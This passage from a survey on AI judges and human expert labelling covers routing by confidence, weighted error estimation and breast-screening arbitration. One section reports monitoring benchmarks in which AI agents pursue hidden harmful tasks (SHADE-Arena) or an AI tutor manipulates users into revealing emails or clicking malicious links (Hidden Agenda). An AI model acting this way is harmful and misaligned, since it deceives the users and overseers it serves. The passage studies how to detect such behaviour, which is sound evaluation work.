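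When a cheap judge's confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger judge, and the system abstains only if every judge falls below its threshold. On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement with people, a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo judged 55.7% of comparisons. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the method's guarantee. Using GPT-4 Turbo alone and accepting its confidence scores without adjustment met the target in only 42.0%. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the chain reached 80% agreement while judging 79.1% of them, although GPT-4 Turbo without abstention agreed with people on about 78%. These models are now old, but the threshold test works with any judge.

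The method guarantees a level of agreement with people, not accuracy. In the DeepMind study, the human majority was right on 80.6% of sentences. A perfect judge that never abstained would therefore agree with that majority only 80.6% of the time and would miss a 90% target. A judge that agreed with the majority on 90% of sentences could be right on anywhere from 70.6% to 90.6%. The method counts every disagreement as the judge's error, even when the judge is right and the human majority is wrong.

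People disagreed somewhat more on the items where the system abstained. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on these items, compared with 90.2% on the items the system judged. With three annotators per item, the lowest possible figure is 67%. So people mostly agreed even on the abstained items, and many of the abstentions probably reflect a weakness in the judge that an expert could correct.

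*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) instead uses features of the item to predict which comparisons are worth sending to people. Miranda and colleagues used MultiPref, which has both human and AI labels for each comparison. They trained reward models, which score answers for use in training, on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and measured how good each reward model was. They then trained a further model on these results to make the prediction, using features such as the subject, the complexity of the request and how similar the two answers were. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. This approach estimates the value of a human label directly, without predicting disagreement. But it estimates the label's value for training a reward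 model, which may differ from its value for finding errors in a batch.

Later systems have changed both the guarantee and who gets the uncertain items. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar test to factual questions. If the judge is uncertain, it looks up evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it passes the item to a person. The guarantee concerns correctness instead of human agreement, and limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) returns to human agreement and extends the guarantee to choices among several answers. The judge first makes a shortlist that is very likely to contain the answer people prefer, then chooses from it or abstains. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the uncertain items go to a stronger AI judge instead of a person.

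### A hard test across nine sources

All these systems rely on the assumption that an AI's confidence or an item's features show where human input would help. In their study of human-AI complementarity, Xu and colleagues tested this assumption for confidence on a much wider range of tasks. They used 1,886 items from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual questions, long documents and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They left one source out of the routing experiments because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of that source's test items.

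For each of the remaining 1,586 items, they ran GPT-5-mini 20 times and took the most common answer, with its average stated confidence. They also collected at least three human answers per item from a pool of 420 online workers, who could search the web. They used 40% of the items to adjust the confidence scores and choose routing thresholds, then tested both on the other 952. The human majority was right on 49.9% of these, the AI on 68.9%, and the best routing rule on 69.3%.

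The gain of 0.4 points amounts to four items. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. Their plan called for 1,500 items to detect a gain like the 1.6 points in the DeepMind study, but the test set was smaller. The result therefore can't show whether routing helped slightly or not at all, and the cases where routing went wrong are better evidence.

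| Test items | Number | Average AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 0.811 |
| Only the AI right | 266 | 0.766 |
| Only the human majority right | 85 | 0.652 |
| Both wrong | 211 | 0.521 |

Routing could raise accuracy only on the items in the third row, 8.9% of the total, and the routing rule sent people just 9 of those 85. The AI was least confident on items that people also got wrong, so a low confidence threshold mostly sends people questions they can't answer. A high threshold also sends them many items that the AI got right and they got wrong. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have reached only 69.5% accuracy.

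Confidence was least useful for detecting deception. The three deception datasets contain transcripts of AI assistants, and the task was to judge whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Across 306 transcripts, none of 39 ways of calculating the AI judge's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. The best scored 0.523, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Adjusting the confidence scores can't fix this, because they contain almost no information about which answers are wrong.

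These datasets also seem to offer the most room for improvement, though most of the apparent gain could come from chance. They made up 19% of the test set but supplied 28 of the 85 items on which only people were right. On SHADE-Arena, where agents have a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, always choosing the correct answer when the human and AI disagreed would have added 21.9 points to the AI's accuracy. With two raters guessing at random on yes/no questions, the gain would be 25 points, because each would be right alone a quarter of the time. The human majority was right on 42.2% of the SHADE-Arena test items and the AI on 57.8%, whereas always answering "suspicious" would have been right on about 67% of the full set.

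The reference labels on SHADE-Arena are doubtful as well. A transcript counted as deceptive if the agent completed its hidden task, and as innocent if it did not. An agent that tried to sabotage something and failed would count as innocent, and a judge that correctly found its behaviour suspicious would be marked wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini was so often confident in answers that were marked wrong there.

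Hidden Agenda, where an AI tutor tries to manipulate a user, provides better evidence that people and AI have different strengths. The human majority and the AI were each right over 80% of the time, but the items only people got right involved social pressure, for example to get a researcher's email address, while those only the AI got right involved technical threats, such as a disguised link. On factual search questions, all 12 items that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI did better on questions that required combining several facts. A developer could route items by features like these without collecting both a human and an AI label for each. But the researchers noticed these patterns by reading the disputed items afterwards, so a routing rule based on the patterns would need testing on new items.

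### Help from the AI on low-confidence items

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the items it was least confident about. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 low-confidence test items, this raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| | People alone | With the AI's two answers | Change |
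|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

The researchers conclude that people relied on the AI too much. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. But they did not become less accurate where the AI was wrong, unlike the raters in the DeepMind study who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. There is good evidence that accuracy rose where the AI was right, but only weak evidence that it rose less elsewhere. The two gains differ by about 12 points, and a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that difference.

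A different form of help got all 17 deception items in this test wrong. The AI split each item into smaller questions, passed the ones it was unsure of to people, and combined the answers. For a conversation in which a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, it produced ten questions about gardening, the subject of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

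### What observed disagreement would have selected

Comparing the two labels directly would have found all 85 items on which only people were right. But people would have had to answer all 952 items, and the disagreement subset would have contained between 37% and 57% of the test set. It would have included the 351 items on which exactly one side was right, plus up to 190 on which both sides were wrong but gave different answers. The yes/no deception items can't add to this second group, because two wrong answers on them always match.

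An expert who only chose between the two answers would have had to be right on more than 76% of those 351 items to improve on always siding with the AI. An expert who could also give a third answer would have more errors to correct. If the human and the AI gave different wrong answers on two-thirds of the 190 items, the AI would have been wrong on about 44% of disputed items, compared with 31% of all items. An expert label on a disputed item would then be worth about 1.4 times as much as one on a random item, compared with nearly three times as much in the worked example with independent errors.

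## Estimating overall error from a sample full of disputed items

If a developer sends disputed items to experts first, the expert labels will contradict the judge far more often than they would across the whole batch. This is fine for correcting mistakes, but to estimate how often the judge is wrong overall, the developer has to weight the labels and also get expert labels on some undisputed items.

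Suppose a developer has 10,000 items and flags 2,000 of them as likely disputes. Experts check 200 flagged items and 200 unflagged ones. They find that the judge was wrong on 60 of the flagged items (30%) and 2 of the unflagged ones (1%). Pooling the labels gives 62 errors in 400, or 15.5%. But flagged items make up half of the sample and only a fifth of the batch. Weighting each group by its real size gives

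$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 6.8\%.$$

Counting how many errors in the batch each sampled error stands for gives the same answer. A flagged item had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each error among the flagged items stands for 10. An unflagged item had a 1 in 40 chance, so each error stands for 40. The estimate is therefore $60 \times 10 + 2 \times 40 = 680$ errors in 10,000 items.

After weighting, the estimate from the uneven sample has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 400 random labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the number of labels a plain random audit needs as $\theta(1-\theta)/\tau^2$, where $\theta$ is the true rate and $\tau$ is the desired standard error. By this formula, a random audit would need about 860 labels to be as precise as these 400.

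The estimate depends heavily on the two errors found among unflagged items. With 2 errors in 200, the true error rate among unflagged items could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%, which would add between 0.1 and 2.9 points to the overall rate. If the experts had checked only flagged items, the developer would not know the error rate among the other 8,000, and the overall rate could in principle be from about 6% to 86%.

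### Uneven samples in published studies

When researchers check a judge against people, they often sample some kinds of verdict more heavily than others. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two people checked 100 verdicts, 50 passes and 50 fails, and agreed with the judge on 91%. An even split is reasonable because it stops a common verdict from distorting kappa. But in a batch where the judge fails only 5% of outputs, the same result could mean 83% agreement if all nine disagreements were on passes, or 99% if all were on fails.

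*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, also used a deliberately uneven sample of 741 items, and notes that its agreement figures do not estimate agreement on the real test set. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, seven for each combination of experimental condition and judge score. After reweighting, the judge's scores were on average 0.067 points lower than the people's, and this bias did not clearly differ between conditions.

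Weighting is easy in these cases because the researchers chose the sample and can work out each item's chance of selection. A developer who collected disputed items without recording how they were selected has to estimate those chances. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a method for samples with this general kind of bias. The method combines human ratings with ratings from a model that simulates raters with particular backgrounds. "Doubly robust" estimators generally work if either the model that predicts ratings or the model that estimates selection chances is correct, but they can fail if both are wrong.

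### Using the judge's label on every item

The judge has labelled the whole batch, and a developer can use those labels to make the estimate more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the judge's average and corrects it with expert labels on a random sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, write the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

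Here $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict on an answer (1 for accurate, 0 for inaccurate) and $s$ is the expert's. The first term averages the judge's verdicts over $N$ answers without expert labels. The second is the average correction on the $n$ answers that have both a judge's verdict and an expert's. If the judge passes 80% of answers and the experts' labels on the sample average 5 points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 75%. A biased judge does not bias the result, because the correction from a random sample cancels the judge's bias on average.

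With *active statistical inference*, the developer can give some items, such as disputed ones, a higher chance of an expert label than others. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) describes the method, which has five steps.

1. The judge labels every item. Call its label $f(X_i)$.
2. The developer gives each item a chance of selection, $\pi(X_i)$. This can depend on anything known before the expert reads the item, including whether a human rater disagreed with the judge.
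3. A random draw decides whether an expert labels the item. If so, $\xi_i$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. For each selected item, the developer subtracts the judge's label from the expert's label, $Y_i$, and divides the difference by the item's chance of selection.
5. The developer adds these corrections to the judge's labels and averages over all $n$ items.

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i) + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\,(Y_i - f(X_i))\right)$$

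Suppose the judge in the example passed 8,000 of the 10,000 answers. Of its 60 errors on flagged items, 50 were wrong passes and 10 were wrong fails, so the net correction is $-40$. Dividing by the selection chance of 1/10 makes this $-400$. Both unflagged errors were wrong passes, and dividing by 1/40 makes them $-80$. The estimate is $8{,}000 - 400 - 80 = 7{,}520$ accurate answers, or 75.2%. Without the division, the average correction would be $-10.5$ points, and the estimate would be too low at 69.5%. (The example fixes the number of labels in each group instead of making a separate draw for each item, but the weights are the same.)

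Dividing by the selection probability removes the bias because it makes each item's correction count once on average. If an item has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, its correction counts ten times when an expert labels it and not at all otherwise. The item's expected contribution is therefore $f + (Y - f) = Y$, the expert's label.

This fails for any item with no chance of selection. Its contribution is always $f$, so if the judge got it wrong, the mistake stays in the estimate however many other items the experts label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a minimum chance of selection for every item. Its estimates then do not require the judges to be unbiased or the judges' errors to be independent. The method also lets a developer check the results as labels arrive and stop once the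 estimate is precise enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

To estimate overall error best, an item's chance of getting an expert label should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, which for a yes/no label is the square root of the judge's error rate. The judge in the example is 30 times as likely to be wrong on a flagged item as on an unflagged one, so a flagged item should be only about 5.5 times as likely to get an expert label. With 400 labels, about 230 would go to flagged items and 170 to unflagged ones. A developer who only wanted to correct mistakes would use all 400 on flagged items and correct about 120 mistakes instead of 62.

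In the earlier worked example with independent errors, the AI is wrong on about 35% of disputed items and 3.3% of agreed ones, so disputed items should be about 3.3 times as likely to get an expert label. With observed disputes, this ratio may be much lower. In the nine-source test by Xu and colleagues, the earlier estimate that the AI was wrong on 44% of disputed items implies that it was wrong on about 18% of agreed ones. The ratio is then only 1.6, not far from sampling at random.

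### When targeted sampling loses to random sampling

Suppose the developer in the example trusts the flags too much and uses 395 labels on flagged items and 5 on unflagged ones. The estimate is still unbiased. But about 95% of the time, the experts find no errors among the five unflagged items, and the estimate is near 6%. The rest of the time they usually find one, which stands for 1,600 errors, and the estimate jumps to about 22%. The standard error is 3.6 percentage points, nearly three times that of a random sample.

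Even an equal split can do worse than random sampling if the flags miss many of the judge's errors. If the judge were wrong on 10% of unflagged items instead of 1%, labeling 200 items from each group would give a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 1.7 for labeling 400 items chosen at random.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They estimated the share of people in a Pew survey who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a small model to predict each person's answer and sampling more heavily where it was uncertain. When they trained the model on little data, its uncertainty did not predict its errors well. Targeted sampling was then less precise than random sampling with the same predictions, because some people had extremely small chances of selection. They saw similar instability when they used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for human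 labelling. If a model is often wrong when it is 99% confident, those mistakes are very unlikely to be selected, and any that are selected get a very large weight.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to mix the targeted selection probabilities with equal ones. They estimate the judge's errors from an initial batch of labels, choose the mixture that should give the most precise result, and then move it closer to random sampling in case those estimates are wrong. In the 395-and-5 example, going halfway by their preferred formula would change the split to about 327 and 73 and reduce the standard error from 3.6 points to 1.1. In their experiments, the mixed method was essentially never worse than either random or fully targeted sampling.

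But random sampling may be a weak baseline. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with a simpler one that also uses the judge. The simpler method sorts items into ten groups by the judge's score, takes human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and averages them, weighting each group by size. The data included three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. People had already labelled every item, so the researchers could reveal a quarter of the labels at a time and compare each estimate with the result from all the labels.

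Without sorting by score, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the full result) was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for many of the question-answering systems. After sorting, even the best possible linear correction of the human average with the judge's scores reduced the error by only 1% to 5%, because sorting had already used most of the information in the scores.

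More elaborate ways of choosing items had mixed results.

| Method | Systems (of 19) with lower error than proportional sampling |
|---|---|
| More labels where the judge's scores imply uncertainty | 13 |
| More labels where a pilot round found variable errors | 14 |
| Active inference with a fixed limit on labels | 7 |
| Li and colleagues' mixed method | 4 |

The mixed method beat random sampling within the same procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but its advantage mostly disappeared when the alternative also used the judge's scores. The mixed method used more labels than intended in about 48% of runs, though allowing for this did not change the count of four.

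The count of 13 in the first row also doesn't show how large some of the losses were. The effect of sampling by the judge's uncertainty ranged from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge gave almost perfect scores to the answers in the top group, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. But people accepted only 77% of those answers. In the best case, people agreed completely about the answers in the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels from those groups to others lost no accuracy. The pilot method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, because the pilot results influenced both which labels came next and how much weight the pilot labels had.

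Better estimates for most systems also did not lead to better rankings. With 100 labels per system, sampling by the judge's uncertainty misidentified the best system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling. Liu and colleagues did not group items by human-AI disagreement, which might separate good labels from bad ones more sharply because it uses extra information from the rater. Their results still suggest treating disputed and agreed items as two groups, sampling each in proportion to its size, and oversampling disputes only if there is evidence that agreed items contain few errors.

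Comparing groups is harder than estimating one rate. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They compared choosing items for human labeling at random with two targeted methods. One takes only the items on which the model is least confident. Every other item has no chance of selection, so weighting can't make the sample representative. The other method samples by predicted error but draws 10% of its sample uniformly at random, so every item has some chance of selection.

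Of the methods they tested, using about 100 human labels alone often protected best against false positives, with a rate of around 10%. Mixing human and model labels without correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%. But a method can also have a low false-positive rate because it misses most real differences. Labels assigned at random produced false positives in only 8% of cases but missed 93% of the real differences. The statistical corrections had a milder form of this problem, bringing false positives down to the intended level but raising the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. A developer who uses corrected labels to check whether a new model is less safe than an old one could therefore easily miss a real decline.

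### How many expert labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve with randomly sampled labels. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Using the judge can multiply the effective number of expert labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

High agreement does not guarantee a high correlation. In the earlier example with 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.44, the correlation is also 0.44 if the rater's labels are true. That makes $\rho^2$ about 0.20, so 100 expert labels together with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 125 without it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. It also recommends tuning the judge on separate data, because a judge tuned on the expert-labelled items will look more accurate on them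 than on the rest of the batch.

If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it assesses, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The judge can at most double the value of the expert labels, no matter how many verdicts it gives. This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench. With yes/no verdicts, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, and raised the gain slightly above two for one model that was 5% less accurate than the judge.

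A developer can exceed the limit when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as it may be when the judge can run a test or look up a source. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The proof also assumes random sampling. The 400 labels in the flagged example were worth about 860 random ones, slightly more than twice as many, because the flags are very informative. In Dorner and colleagues' tests of newly released models, adding the judge's verdicts to a stratified sample rarely gained more than a factor of two over the stratified sample alone.

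The same limit applies to ordinary human raters. If their majority vote is less accurate than the model they are rating, their labels, however many the developer buys, can at most double the value of a random sample of expert labels.

### When few items have two expert labels

All these methods treat the expert label as correct. To check this, a developer needs items that two experts have labelled independently, and most studies have few. In the workflow study, both people labelled only 22 of the 100 items. They agreed on 20, but with so few items the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 99%.

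A small overlap can also be unrepresentative. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes a dataset in which four experts rated only six counselling sessions in common. Krippendorff's alpha on those sessions was just 0.24, partly because the sessions varied little in quality. Larger sets with two ratings per session had given reliability of 0.77 to 0.85, using a related measure. In another dataset, where four experts all rated the same 24 sessions, a single rating had a reliability of 0.53 and the average of four had 0.82.

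If the items rated by two experts come mostly from the disputed set, the experts' agreement rate needs weighting too. Suppose pairs of experts agree on 80% of disputed items and 98% of the rest. A sample with 50 of each would show 89% agreement, but the rate for a whole batch in which 20% of items are disputed would be 94.4%.

Expert mistakes matter most where judge errors are rare. If experts wrongly contradict a correct judge 1% of the time, they will report about two errors in 200 unflagged items even if the judge made none. In the flagged example, that would account for the whole unflagged error rate and add 0.8 points to the overall estimate. Having a second expert read those two items would take very little work, whereas labeling another 200 unflagged items would only reduce the standard error from about 0.86 to 0.76 points. But rereading only the labels that contradict the judge can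 only lower the estimated error rate, so the second expert should also read a random sample of the labels that agree with the judge.

Some tests don't require shared items or raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which does not need the same annotators throughout, compares agreement within a panel that includes the AI judge with agreement among humans alone. The paper recommends using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because when agreement is too low, even an uninformative judge can pass. Humans often disagree with each other on disputed items, so an uninformative judge could pass such a test if it is run on the disagreement subset alone.

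### Which figure to report

A developer should use the weighted figure for any claim about the whole batch, such as the judge's overall error rate, the share of a model's answers that are accurate, or the rate of harmful replies. Comparisons between models or between judges also need weighted figures, because each model or judge produces a different set of disputes.

The judge's error rate on the subset is more useful for managing disputes. If the judge is wrong on 30% of flagged items, the developer can expect about 30 corrections for every 100 of them that experts label, and can decide whether the corrections are worth the cost of the labels.

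The error rate on flagged items is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a new judge reduces the number of flagged items from 2,000 to 1,000 out of 10,000, and still gets 1% of unflagged items wrong. Its error rate on flagged items rises from 30% to 40%, but the overall error rate falls from 6.8% to 4.9%. Readers can calculate both rates if the developer publishes the size of each group and the number of items checked and errors found in each.

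## Who settles a disputed item, and how well

Premise 3 is that someone can settle the disputes that have a right answer. In the worked example with independent errors, always siding with the AI is 65% accurate, so whoever settles the disputes needs to do better than that.

### The options

Settling disputed items by a default rule takes the least effort. A developer can always side with the AI, always side with the human, or treat an item as faulty whenever either flags it. The last rule suits tasks where missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm.

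Sometimes one default label can settle nearly all the disputed items. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, two AI judges disagreed on 530 cases, and the authors labelled 520 of them sycophantic. Labelling every disputed case sycophantic would have matched the authors' labels 98% of the time. The developer has to read some disputes to choose the default, but a sample is enough. If 50 randomly chosen disputes all get the same label, that label very likely fits more than 94% of all the disputes.

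Adding another reader of the same kind as the first may help very little. In the DeepMind study, single unassisted raters were right on about 67% of the sentences on which the AI judge was least confident. A reader who did equally well on the disputed items in the worked example would raise final accuracy from 88% to only 88.6%. When this reader sides with the first human, the chance that the human is right is still only about 53%, because the AI was more likely to be right before the extra reading. If two further readers both side with the human and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 69%.

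The more expensive options are a panel of experts and a structured exchange, in which the two sides, or AI systems arguing for them, give their reasons before someone decides.

### Whom experts side with

The most direct evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests for search systems. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers that cite sources. For each sentence, the assessor and GPT-4o each labelled the cited passage as giving full, partial or no support. They agreed 56% of the time when the assessors worked alone, and 72% of the time when the assessors could see GPT-4o's label.

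An independent human judge then relabelled 537 randomly chosen disputed pairs of sentence and passage from scratch.

| Independent judge's label | First assessor worked alone | First assessor saw GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Same as the first assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Different from both | 18% | 11% |

The second column is more surprising because those assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, yet the independent judge still sided with GPT-4o more often. The original assessors had sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o's mistakes included treating police and security specialists as the same.

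Some of GPT-4o's advantage probably comes from leniency. The independent judge chose "full support" for half of the pairs, the first assessors chose "no support" for 47%, and GPT-4o usually gave the more generous label in a dispute. When assessors worked alone, a judge who always answered "full support" would have matched GPT-4o on about 36% of disputes and the assessor on about 24%. The independent judge's actual gap was wider, but its agreement with GPT-4o was weak, with a kappa of 0.29. With only one independent judge, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from error and how much from different standards.

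Thakur and colleagues also used a second AI model, Llama 3.1 405B, as the further reader. In the same condition, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. A developer who used Llama as a tie-breaker would have sided with GPT-4o much more often than the independent human did. The two models probably share some tendencies in how they judge, so Llama's agreement is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is right than a person's would be.

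Experts have also sided with the AI judge in medicine. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 834 sections of chatbot answers to medical questions. In nearly all of them, either the first annotators had disagreed with each other or only the AI judge, GPT-5, had reported a factual error. Medical experts agreed with the AI judge on 72% of the sections and with the first annotators on 27%. For a separate group of fact-checkers, the figures were 77% and 32%.

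This result favors the AI judge less than it appears to. The experts found an error in 84% of the sections, so a rule that marked every section as faulty would have matched them more often than GPT-5 did.

There is also little evidence that another expert would pick out the same sections as error-free. Two of the experts read the same 114 sections and agreed on 81%, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement because both reported errors so often. Pairs of fact-checkers disagreed on 33% of the sections they both read.

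The set also contained almost no undisputed sections, so it can't show whether the experts would have reported errors in most of what they read. *JEV-as-a-Judge* handled this better by adding a control sample of items on which both of its AI judges had matched the benchmark. In two comparisons, its human readers favoured the stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra, by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points of accuracy more than the benchmark's labels did.

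A developer can also send disputes to more senior experts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had pairs of specialists diagnose 300 patients at a Johannesburg hospital. The two most senior panels then reviewed the 20 cases on which the specialists differed most from the consensus of the AI models, with access to both sets of diagnoses. The researchers report that the results favoured the AI models. But these 20 cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, so they are weak evidence about ordinary disputes, and they are also the cases where the first panel was most likely to have made a mistake.

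### Breast screening with AI as the second reader

All these studies treat experts' opinions as final. Breast screening offers a better test, because it eventually becomes clear which women had cancer. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

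Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, analysed past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader's with one from an AI system made by Google. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it, both with the AI as second reader and with the original two human readers. Their decisions did not affect the women's care.

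Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. They rose by only 22% at the other centre, which already arbitrated every recall. If one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, the total work still falls by about a third on these counts. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 40%. But a centre would need more people qualified to arbitrate, and it would still need two human readers for the 8.7% of women whose images the AI could not process.

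For each arrangement, the table shows sensitivity (the share of women with cancer who were recalled) and specificity (the share of women without cancer who were not recalled). In the "before" columns, a woman counts as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
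| Cancers found between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

With the AI as second reader, arbitration cut false recalls from about 5,300 to 1,440. It also cut the number of women with cancer who were recalled from 473 to 356, or one fewer for every 33 false recalls avoided. Many doctors would accept that trade, since a false recall means worry and further tests for a healthy woman. But arbitration also removed almost all of the AI's advantage in sensitivity over a human second reader, which fell from 9.7 percentage points to 1.2 (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2).

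The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly recalled. Doctors had found 13 of the cancers at the original screening. Another 28 women developed symptoms before their next appointment, and the next round of screening, about three years later, found the remaining 52 cancers.

The study found the 80 later cancers only because it followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. If it had counted only cancers found at the original screening, those 80 decisions would have looked like correct dismissals of false alarms. The AI also could not have shown any advantage, because the original human readers had, by definition, flagged every cancer found at that screening. Developers face the same problem when they treat the adjudicator's verdict as the reference label. If the adjudicator wrongly overrules the AI, the AI's correct answer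 is scored as an error, and only a later outcome or an independent check can reveal the mistake.

The AI recalled some of these women without correctly marking their cancer. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93. The AI marked only the right place for 24 women, and both right and wrong places for 20. For four women with more than one cancer, it found one and missed another. For the other 36, it did not mark the cancer correctly. If an arbitrator looked at the marked area in one of those 36 cases and saw nothing suspicious, they judged the evidence correctly, even though the woman had cancer.

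Even so, the arbitrators seem to have been poor at telling the AI's early detections from its false alarms. The published percentages imply that the AI recalled about 105 of the 371 women whose cancers had been missed at the original screening and appeared later. The arbitrators overruled 80 of these recalls (about 76%) and 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of healthy women (74%).

This may be partly because 93% of the women whose cases went to arbitration did not have cancer, so the arbitrators were used to false alarms. The AI had also marked more wrong places on the 93 wrongly overruled cases than on cancers in general (1.27 per woman, compared with 0.52). Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all women in the AI arrangement's arbitrations. Only the readers could compare the old and new images, and they may have dismissed a real cancer because the area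 had not changed.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from the same system when arbitration is left out. Across five screening services, using it as the second reader raised cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. These gains count every woman whom either reader recalled, so they assume that arbitrators never dismiss a correct recall. After arbitration in the two-centre study, detection was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, not a significant difference.

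### Adding a review instead of replacing a reader

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a safer arrangement with real patients in Aberdeen. In this study, called GEMINI, 10,889 women had the usual two human readings, with arbitration where needed. The readers could not see the AI's opinion until this had finished. If the AI recommended a recall and the humans had decided against one, the case went to an additional review.

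Reviewers looked at 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the arbitrators had not seen the AI's opinion. Most reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. By far the most common reason for dismissing the AI's recommendation was that the image had not changed since the previous mammogram.

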